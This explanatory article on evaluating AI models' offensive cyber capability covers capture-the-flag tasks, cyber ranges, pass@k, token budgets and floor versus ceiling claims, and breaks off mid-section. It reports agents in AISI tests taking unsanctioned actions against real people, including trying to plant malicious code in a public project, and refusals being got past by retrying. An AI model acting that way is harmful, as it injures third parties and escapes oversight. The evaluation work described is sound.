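# Relative Ranking and Absolute Ceiling in Evaluations of AI Offensive Cyber Capability

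## How offensive cyber evaluations of AI work

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The evaluator prepares a target, gives the model a goal, such as reading a protected file, and records whether the model achieves it. The first such tests for language models were mostly multiple-choice questions. Evaluators then turned to puzzles from hacking competitions, and later to long attack scenarios, as Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* recounts. Irregular is a security company that sells newer tests, so it has an interest in calling the old ones outdated, but government results support that view. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks in the spring of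 2024. By April 2026, Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was solving expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

### One run from start to finish

The simplest case is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security puzzle that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag, from a target system. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) analyses AISI's runs on 71 of these tasks. A typical run needs two small virtual computers. The model works from one, and the other holds the target, perhaps a web server with a flaw and a flag stored where ordinary visitors can't read it. Both run inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the evaluator's own systems.

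A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator places it in a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep track of its work. The model receives the objective and writes some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model responds with more reasoning and another command. This loop, which researchers call ReAct (for reasoning and acting), often continues for hours.

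Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once. In the standard set-up of McFadyen and colleagues, once the record of the run passes 130,000 tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word), the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that the model writes. Any detail the summary omits is lost from the record, which could include a password from the first hour.

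The run stops when the model submits the correct flag or exhausts its token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write in one attempt, including its private reasoning. The budget for the 71 CTF tasks was 50 million tokens. A program checks each submission by comparing it with the real flag. AISI's set-up gives the model the result, so a wrong answer need not end the attempt. AISI runs each task five times, each from a clean state, and averages the results.

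The scaffold, tools, budget, number of attempts, feedback and scoring are fixed for each evaluation and together make up its protocol. The same model can score very differently under another protocol, so a score describes the model only under the protocol used.

### Four kinds of task

CTF tasks remain the main type of test because they are easy to grade and repeat. AISI's main collection, its narrow suite, has 96 self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography. AISI uses a subset of 70 for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need to complete them.

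| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks in the 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The labels are approximate. In December 2025 AISI put the apprentice level at under one year of experience. The expert level has only eight tasks, so solving one more or one fewer changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

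AISI also gives every task in the suite a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that it timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI uses these lengths to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

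A CTF task leaves out most of the work around the puzzle. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists the usual gaps: nearly all the targets run Linux, every machine on the small network can reach every other, there are few false leads, and almost nobody models the monitoring that a real intruder would have to evade. Players also publish their solutions to competition tasks, so those solutions may be in a model's training data.

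A different kind of test starts from a known flaw. Turning a bug that crashes a program into a working attack is hard even for specialists. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, built 898 such tasks from real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent (the model together with its scaffold) receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run code with privileges that it should not have. To succeed, it must capture a flag, and a second AI agent must confirm from the record of the run that the attack used the intended flaw rather than an easier shortcut. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, both with the standard defences switched off. Since every task provides the flaw, these results don't measure whether either model could have found it.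 In *CyberGym*, a related benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, the agent only has to write an input that triggers the flaw described.

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine separate skills in a long, multi-step attack on a simulated network. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking data out of a protected internal database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI counts the steps completed, so a run that stalls halfway gets partial credit, whereas a CTF task would score it zero. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

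"The Last Ones" makes attacks easier, though, because the agent starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, there is no defensive software, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had gained access.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The agent starts on one machine without login credentials for the network, and its one objective is to gain administrator control of the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That model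 succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zero Energy still has no human or AI team responding to the intrusion, no real users and no cloud services. A configuration error also gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

The remaining option is to give the agent real software or devices with no planted vulnerabilities. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* does this with databases, phones, routers and other current products, so a successful attack exposes a weakness in something people use. However, nobody knows in advance how hard a task is, or in some cases whether a solution exists. The targets also change with every update, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

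### One attempt or many

A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because it generates its text partly at random. Evaluators summarise this in two ways. The measure pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds; across a suite it is the average success rate. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

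pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so its pass@10 is about 65%. The same model can therefore look poor on pass@1 and fairly dangerous on pass@10.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using a suite's average success rate in it can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the average across ten tasks is 10%. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, ten attempts at each will solve between six and seven of them on average. But if the model always solves one task and never solves the other nine, even a thousand attempts at each will solve only one.

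Evaluators can also estimate pass@k from runs they already have. Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of its first 10 attempts, so its pass@1 was 30%. There are 120 ways to pick three of those 10 runs, and 85 of them include at least one success, so its pass@3 was about 71%. Both figures are rough because they come from only 10 runs.

Published results often mix the two measures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% (pass@1) on ten long attack scenarios and succeeded at least once on nine of them (pass@k). Pass@k is the relevant measure when an attacker can retry unnoticed against a target that stays the same. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Pass@1 is then more realistic, and the attempts are no longer independent.

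### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

AI companies train the models they release to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Evaluators of offensive capability often test models with some or all of these safeguards disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this as common practice in the field, done to assess the most that a model can do. Wang and colleagues also ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled.

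Testing models without safeguards makes sense because a model that refuses a task and a model that cannot do it both fail to return a flag, so a scoring program gives them the same score. Testing with safeguards on is also worthwhile, but it measures how well the safeguards work, and they may not last. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and AISI notes that people with such access can often undo refusal training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some tasks during AISI's tests, a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

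Running these evaluations carries risks. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs, with the developers' classifiers off and internet access on. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but it now requires a positive justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This is safer, though AISI had originally allowed access because a capable human attacker would have it.

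### Who runs the tests and who uses the results

AISI has tested models for cyber capability since 2023. It lists joint work with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), on models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The laboratories also test their own models, partly with suites from Irregular, whose partners include OpenAI and Anthropic. Academic groups build public benchmarks such as ExploitGym, for which the companies supplied model access and helped run some of the experiments. Few of these tests are fully independent of the developers, because only a developer can switch off the safeguards on a closed model.

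AI laboratories use evaluation results to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and which safeguards are sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this process in its report on cyber risk. Governments use the results in their security advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any legacy systems they cannot monitor or patch. The centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

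These users need different things from a score. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, which gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare. That estimate requires only comparing models under the same conditions. A laboratory deciding whether a model is safe to release has to know what a determined attacker could do with it, and the model's rank hardly matters for that decision. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, which leaves little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger at this kind of attack. But because GPT-6.2 Astra never failed, the test doesn't show the limit of its ability.

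## Two kinds of claim: which model is stronger and what a model can do

A relative claim states that one model is stronger or weaker than another under a stated protocol. An absolute claim states what a model can or cannot do, without reference to other models. One test can support both. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reporting on the results, Shen (2026) led with a relative claim in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, while TechInformed led with an absolute one in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Both headlines are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would probably misjudge how much to worry.

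### What goes into a score

Since a score depends on the protocol as well as the model, one can write it as

S(m, T, B, E, O)

Here m is the model, T the set of tasks and B the budget. E is the elicitation, the prompts, tools, scaffold and any further training used to bring out what the model can do. O is the operator, the person who starts the agent and may steer it. S is the average result over many runs, so that luck in a single run has little effect.

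Most tests leave the agent to work alone, so it is easy to overlook the human operator. In Zero Energy, for example, the agent had no human help. According to Help Net Security, AISI noted that a human steering the agent could improve the results, as could a better scaffold or a bigger budget. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

A relative claim about models a and b has the form

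S(a, T, B, E, O) > S(b, T, B, E, O)

The two sides of the inequality differ only in the model. If one model gets 100 million tokens and the other 2.5 million, an evaluator can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. The inequality holds only for the tasks and conditions tested. The claim that model a is better at hacking than model b is much broader, because it requires the same order across all the tasks, budgets and set-ups people care about.

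The most a model could do is a different quantity:

C(m, T) = the maximum of S(m, T, B, E, O) over every B, E and O that the relevant actor could supply

C depends on the actor. A state agency can pay for longer runs than an amateur can, write a scaffold for a particular model, and put experienced people in charge. A statement about the most a model can do is therefore incomplete without a named actor.

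The maximum score is defined for a fixed set of tasks. An evaluator could always raise the score by choosing easier tasks, but it would then no longer measure the ability in question.

### Floors, ceilings and thresholds

Absolute claims come in three forms, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

A floor is a level of capability that a model has been shown to reach. An evaluator can establish one with a single combination of budget, elicitation and operator that works. The set-up can be crude and the budget small, because improving either could only raise the result.

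A model's ceiling, C, is the most it could do with the best elicitation and the largest budget that a relevant actor could supply. To claim that the ceiling is no higher than some level c, an evaluator has to show that no combination of elicitation and budget within the actor's reach would take the model above c. The evaluator can't test every combination, so part of the case always has to rest on argument.

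A threshold claim places the model above or below a line set in advance, such as the level at which a laboratory adds stronger safeguards. A floor at or above the line shows that the model has crossed it, but showing that the model has not crossed it takes a ceiling below the line. Suppose testers have seen a model succeed on 30% of a set of tasks and have good grounds to think that no relevant actor could get it past 70%. The model has crossed a threshold of 20% and has not crossed one of 80%. The evidence doesn't settle whether it has crossed a threshold of 50%, which lies between the floor and the highest plausible ceiling.

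| Input | Relative claim | Floor claim | Ceiling claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The same for both models | Representative of the ability claimed | Representative of the ability claimed |
| Budget | The same for both | Whatever was enough | The largest the actor could supply |
| Elicitation | The same, or equally good for each model | Whatever was enough | The best the actor could supply |
| Operator | The same for both | Whoever was enough | The most skilled the actor could supply |

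Some thresholds that sound absolute are relative. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and said that it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier depends on what other models can do and rises whenever somebody releases a stronger one. A company could therefore keep Moonshot's promise and still release a more dangerous model every year, as long as the frontier kept rising. Moonshot's evidence was also a comparison. On the company's internal benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Removing the data evidently lowered the score, but K3.1 Pro still did better than Kimi K3.

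### Three limits that people call a ceiling

In this field, "the ceiling" can mean a limit of the model, the benchmark or the protocol. The model's ceiling is C, as defined above. The benchmark's ceiling is the highest possible score, such as 100% of tasks or all 32 steps of "The Last Ones". The protocol's ceiling is the highest score a model can reach under the fixed conditions, even if it might score higher with more tokens, more time or better tools.

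GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both reached the benchmark's ceiling on Zero Energy, so the success rate does not distinguish them. However, Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solve, more than two and a half times what GPT-6.2 Astra needed.

A small change to the same test would have produced a protocol ceiling. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least six of the 12 runs used that many or more. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million tokens, as in its CTF runs, and the agent had worked in the same way, at most six runs would have finished. The published score for the same model would have been 50% or lower, and readers might well have taken it for the limit of the model's ability. However, the agent might have used fewer tokens under a tighter limit.

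Evaluators can easily recognise a benchmark's ceiling from perfect scores. Protocol ceilings are harder to spot, because a run that the conditions cut short and a run that would have failed anyway both count as failures. Even a detailed record may not show which happened. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on "The Last Ones", the model kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, a scaffold that tracked the plan better might have taken the model further.

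### How a ranking can be right when every score is too low

Let d(m) be a model's shortfall, the gap between its ceiling and its measured score:

d(m) = C(m) − S(m)

For two models a and b it follows that

S(a) − S(b) = [C(a) − C(b)] − [d(a) − d(b)]

If model a has the higher ceiling, the test ranks the two models correctly whenever d(a) − d(b) is smaller than C(a) − C(b). The protocol can lower every score by a lot and still preserve the order, as long as any extra reduction in the stronger model's score is smaller than the gap between the two ceilings.

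Suppose two models have ceilings of 80% and 60%. A protocol that lowers each score by 30 points gives 50% and 30%. Both scores are far too low, but the ranking is right. If the protocol instead lowers the stronger model's score by 45 points and the weaker one's by only 15, the scores are 35% and 45%, and the ranking is wrong. This could happen if the stronger model needs longer runs, or if the evaluator developed the scaffold on the weaker one. Under very harsh conditions, every model may score zero, and then the scores can't rank them.

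Evaluators cannot observe C, so they cannot check this condition directly, but they can check whether the order stays the same when they change the protocol. AISI has done a version of this. On 70 narrow tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as the older Opus 4.5. When AISI raised the budget twentyfold, to 50 million tokens, and used all 96 tasks, it matched each open model with the same closed models. Yet AISI wrote in the same study that its set-up probably underestimated the most that open-weight models can do, because it had made no special effort to elicit their abilities.

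The ranking was less consistent across different types of task. On AISI's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges but many narrow tasks. In a separate assessment, CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Still, whether GLM-5.2 is as strong as Opus 4.6 depends on the kind of task.

### Do rankings carry over to new tests?

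The best evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of the benchmarks ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes. They drew new images from the original sources, labelled them according to the original instructions and ran existing models from the previous decade on the new test sets. If accuracy were a stable property of a model, the new scores should have matched the old ones to within about a percentage point.

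Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, yet the order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped only from first place to third. AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. A straight line described the relationship on ImageNet well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

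For the top model this gives 71.8%, very close to the measured figure. The line is an example of the condition in the previous section, since the new test lowered all the scores by a rule that kept their order. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so two models ten points apart on the old test were about 17 points apart on the new one. The size of a lead can therefore change between tests even when the order does not, so it is risky to read too much into how far ahead a model is.

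Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. If the cause had been years of tuning models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost less than the older ones. When the team kept only the easiest images from their new pool, the original ImageNet scores came back almost exactly. The absolute scores had depended on how strictly people filtered photographs, which has little to do with the models.

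In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Hardt concludes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

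There are exceptions even for images. *ImageNet Performance No Panacea* describes a Stanford study in which Alexander Ke and colleagues further trained ImageNet models to read X-rays. The models' accuracy on ImageNet did not correlate with how well they then read X-rays. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with tests designed for humans, accepts the evidence for stable rankings, but only for models trained on the same data and compared on related tasks.

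Language models do not meet the first of those conditions. Developers train them on different, mostly undisclosed text, so one model's training data may include far more material like the test than another's. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such differences may explain why one family of models seems better than another. They propose training every model on the same task-related data before testing it.

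Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. When they tested the models as released, the average τ was 0.52, which means that two typical benchmarks disagreed about which model was better in roughly 440 of the 1,830 pairs (ignoring ties). After equal training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 220 disagreements. Benchmarks on the same subject had also conflicted. The average for mathematics was only 0.55 before the extra training and 0.84 after it.

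Some of these conflicts can shrink even without a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that a form of reinforcement learning applied at test time also brought rankings on two mathematics benchmarks into closer agreement.

Zhang and colleagues separate a model's performance as released from its potential, which is its performance after adaptation. Potential in this sense is close to what this field calls a ceiling, although they gave each model only a modest amount of training. Their result suggests that a ranking of models as released can differ a good deal from a ranking by potential. It is uncertain how far this applies to hacking. None of the 24 benchmarks involved computer security, and most were multiple-choice. No model had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside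 a model), whereas Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. This comparison is also hard to run on frontier models because many companies don't let outsiders train their closed models easily.

### The Kimi K3 assessment, sentence by sentence

The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. It is short and carefully worded, and its main sentences make different kinds of claim.

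**Kimi K3 performs significantly below the leading models at developing exploits.** This relative claim rests on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Models earn credit for each stage they reach toward a complete attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. For the order to be wrong, better conditions would have to raise Kimi K3's score by 44 points more than they raised the US average. Refusals don't look like the explanation, because the evaluators had disabled the system-level safeguards on the US models and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The ranking is probably right, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the assessment doesn't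 name the US models.

Differences in training might account for part of the gap. The Decoder cites an unproven allegation by a US official that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so such outputs would contain little about hacking. If the allegation is true, Kimi K3 may be weak at exploits partly because its training data contained few of them, and further training on security material could narrow the gap.

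**Kimi K3's overall cyber capability is below the US trend.** CAISI plots this on a scale that combines several benchmarks, but Kimi K3's position rests on ExploitBench alone because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the evaluators could run. The other models' positions rest on more tasks in more areas of security, so the two sides of the comparison have different values of T. The claim would be wrong if Kimi K3 were much better at, say, web attacks than at browser flaws. UK AISI / CAISI therefore give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

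**Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5.** To match them, Kimi K3 would have to gain 11.5 more steps from better test conditions than the US models did. A scaffold or token limit that suited Kimi K3 unusually badly could explain a gap that large, but the slight underestimate that AISI suspected for other open-weight models could not. The number of complete solves supports the ranking less strongly. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable public models finished it in six and seven. If two models had the same true chance of finishing, a split at least as uneven as one against six would occur about 6% of the time.

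The ranking also depends on using each model's average run rather than its best. One of Kimi K3's runs reached step 32, the end of the range, so the other nine must have averaged only about 15. If the evaluators had ranked models by their best run, Kimi K3 would have tied with every model that has finished the range. The gap between the averages of 17 and 28.5 measures how consistently the models get far, which makes it a good basis for ranking them but a poor guide to how far Kimi K3 can go.

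**Kimi K3 performs above GLM-5.2.** This is also a relative claim, but a much smaller error could reverse it. Kimi K3 led by about eight points on ExploitBench and by six steps on the range, where GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps. GLM-5.2 had tended to stall at about that point in AISI's earlier tests, so one improvement to its scaffold might lift many of its runs at once. However, Kimi K3 led on both tests, which makes a reversal less likely.

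**Kimi K3 is capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems.** The evaluators base this floor claim on the single complete solve, and it applies only when somebody directs the model to attack and the model already has network access. Neither the nine failures nor the stronger performance of the US models counts against the claim, and a larger budget or a better scaffold couldn't overturn it. It would be wrong if the solve was not genuine, for instance because the model found a shortcut that real networks lack, or if "The Last Ones" is easier than the real systems it describes. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge the missing defences and the deliberate route to the goal. The words "weakly defended and vulnerable" cover most of that difference, though real weak networks may still be messier than a simulated one.

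**Kimi K3 failed to develop exploits that achieved arbitrary code execution.** Arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 samples, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average. The opening sentence is the evaluators' and describes what happened in their runs, so it is false only if they recorded the results wrongly. The Decoder reported the result under the heading "Kimi K3 can't crack the hardest exploit levels", which is a claim about the model's ceiling. That claim is true only if no budget, scaffold or further training within an attacker's reach could produce even one success, and zero successes under one protocol fall well short of showing that. UK AISI / CAISI say that they disabled the US models' safeguards to measure "maximal capabilities", but safeguards are only one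 of the factors that can lower a score. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, so attackers can go beyond the tested conditions by running the model for longer, building a scaffold around it or retraining it.

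## How the compute budget changes measured capability

An attacker can improve on an evaluator's budget more easily than on any other part of the protocol, because a bigger budget takes only money, often not much, while a better scaffold takes skill. In July 2026 AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Evaluators still need a limit, because they run many tasks several times each and a stuck agent can keep using tokens indefinitely. But as Irregular argues in *When Success Rates Mislead*, a score under a fixed limit reflects both the model's capability and an arbitrary boundary. Evaluators can measure the boundary's effect by raising it and checking how the score changes.

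### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

An agent uses up its token budget quickly because it rereads the record of its run at every turn. In software tests by McFadyen and colleagues, 250 turns used about 16 million tokens, or roughly 64,000 per turn. At that rate, a budget of 50 million tokens lasts fewer than 800 turns.

Longer tasks usually take agents more turns. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) plots the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task against the time the task would take a skilled human. The plot covers 78 of AISI's own CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In both sets, tasks that take people longer also took agents more tokens. AISI roughly estimates thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. Each point shows the fewest tokens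 recorded for a success, so the pattern probably doesn't come only from agents wasting tokens on long tasks.

AISI describes the relationship between human time and tokens as a power law, in which multiplying one by some factor multiplies the other by that factor raised to a fixed exponent. It puts the exponent at roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but doesn't state which quantity the exponent applies to. If tokens grow as human time to that power, a 20-hour task needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If human time grows as tokens to that power, the 20-hour task needs 20 to 72 times as many. The second reading fits AISI's own examples better, since their token counts rise about a thousandfold between a one-minute task and a one-hour task. It also agrees with *Think Fast* (2026), a study of reasoning questions in which a tenfold increase in human time went with about 15 times as many tokens.

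The fit is loose either way, and individual tasks lie well off the line. The human times are also uncertain. AISI estimated "The Last Ones" at 14 hours in one study and at about 20 in later ones. Tasks that no agent has solved can't appear on the plot. If some long tasks are missing because they need more tokens than AISI allowed, the true relationship is steeper than the plotted one.

Even if token use is only loosely related to task length, a fixed budget reduces success on long tasks more than on short ones, because the agent runs out of tokens before it can make a full attempt. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tight cap also shortens a model's estimated time horizon, because most of the successes it prevents are on long tasks.

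A model that uses many tokens isn't necessarily inefficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI systems use more compute than they used to. They may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more with a human worker, or they may be spending more on the same task relative to what a human would cost. AISI's power law concerns the size of the task. Raising the budget allows for both, since the agent can finish longer tasks and make more attempts at short ones.

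### From single runs to a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's success rate at each compute budget in the tested range. METR (2026) similarly treats ability in general as a curve of score against money, time or tokens spent.

McFadyen and colleagues build the curve from individual runs. For run i, let s_i be the final score, which on a CTF task is 1 if the agent found the flag and 0 if it didn't. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The curve for the run is

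S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the model's curve is the average over all N runs:

y(t) = (1/N) × the sum of S_i(t)

Suppose an agent makes five runs at a task with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. It finds the flag after 3 million tokens in one run, 8 million in another and 30 million in a third, and in the other two it uses up the budget and fails. The curve of success rate against budget is zero below 3 million tokens, 20% from 3 million, 40% from 8 million and 60% from 30 million. An evaluator who had stopped the same runs at 10 million tokens would have reported 40% instead of 60%.

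One set of runs at the largest budget therefore gives the score at every smaller budget. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which is reasonable if it doesn't know its limit. The score can't fall as the budget grows, because a run that succeeds within one budget also counts as a success at every larger budget.

To check whether a model was still improving when its budget ran out, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

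g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log10(2), about 0.301, gives g, the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as having levelled off if g is below 1.

That threshold is very low. A suite of 71 tasks with five runs each has 355 runs, so one success adds 0.28 points to the score. If only one run succeeds in the second half of the budget, g is 0.94 and the curve counts as level. If two runs succeed, g is 1.9 and the curve counts as still rising. The measure is good at detecting small continued improvements, but a rising curve on its own doesn't mean that a larger budget would make much difference.

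Readers of published results often can't make this check. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on their seven benchmarks, and 42 of them didn't disclose a token limit.

### Results on hacking tasks

Until late 2025, small budgets did little to lower measured capability. Models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with Irregular that found this had changed. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both condensed the record of long runs.

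Success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but newer models gained more. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve roughly another 8% of AISI's tasks. AISI's runs cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, so even these late successes were affordable. AISI cautions that it made too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely, and that it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the models.

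McFadyen and colleagues extended the analysis to ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Mythos Preview of April 2026. On the 71 CTF tasks, all ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. Once they had begun to solve tasks, the newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. Kendall's τ between this rate of gain and release date was 0.94, so the models rank in almost the same order on both. The study reuses data that AISI had already collected, so it improves on the earlier analysis but doesn't independently replicate the result.

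Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran a separate check using Cybench, a public set of 39 CTF challenges from hacking competitions. They limited the cost of each run without telling the agents, and ran every challenge three times. They then rescored the recorded runs, counting a run as a failure if its cost passed $0.80 before it succeeded.

| Model | Limit during the run | Score with an $0.80 cap | Score at the full limit | Gain in points |
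|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 |

The two small gains are easy to misread. DeepSeek V4 Pro's zero gain is an artefact, because its runs had stopped at $0.75, below the $0.80 cap. GPT-5.5 failed in 7 of its 117 runs, and Kassianik and colleagues classed all seven as refusals. It therefore succeeded in every run that it didn't refuse, and a larger budget would not have raised its score much. A small budget most misrepresents models like Opus 4.8, since the lower cap removes a quarter of its successes.

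### Why two curves on "The Last Ones" levelled off

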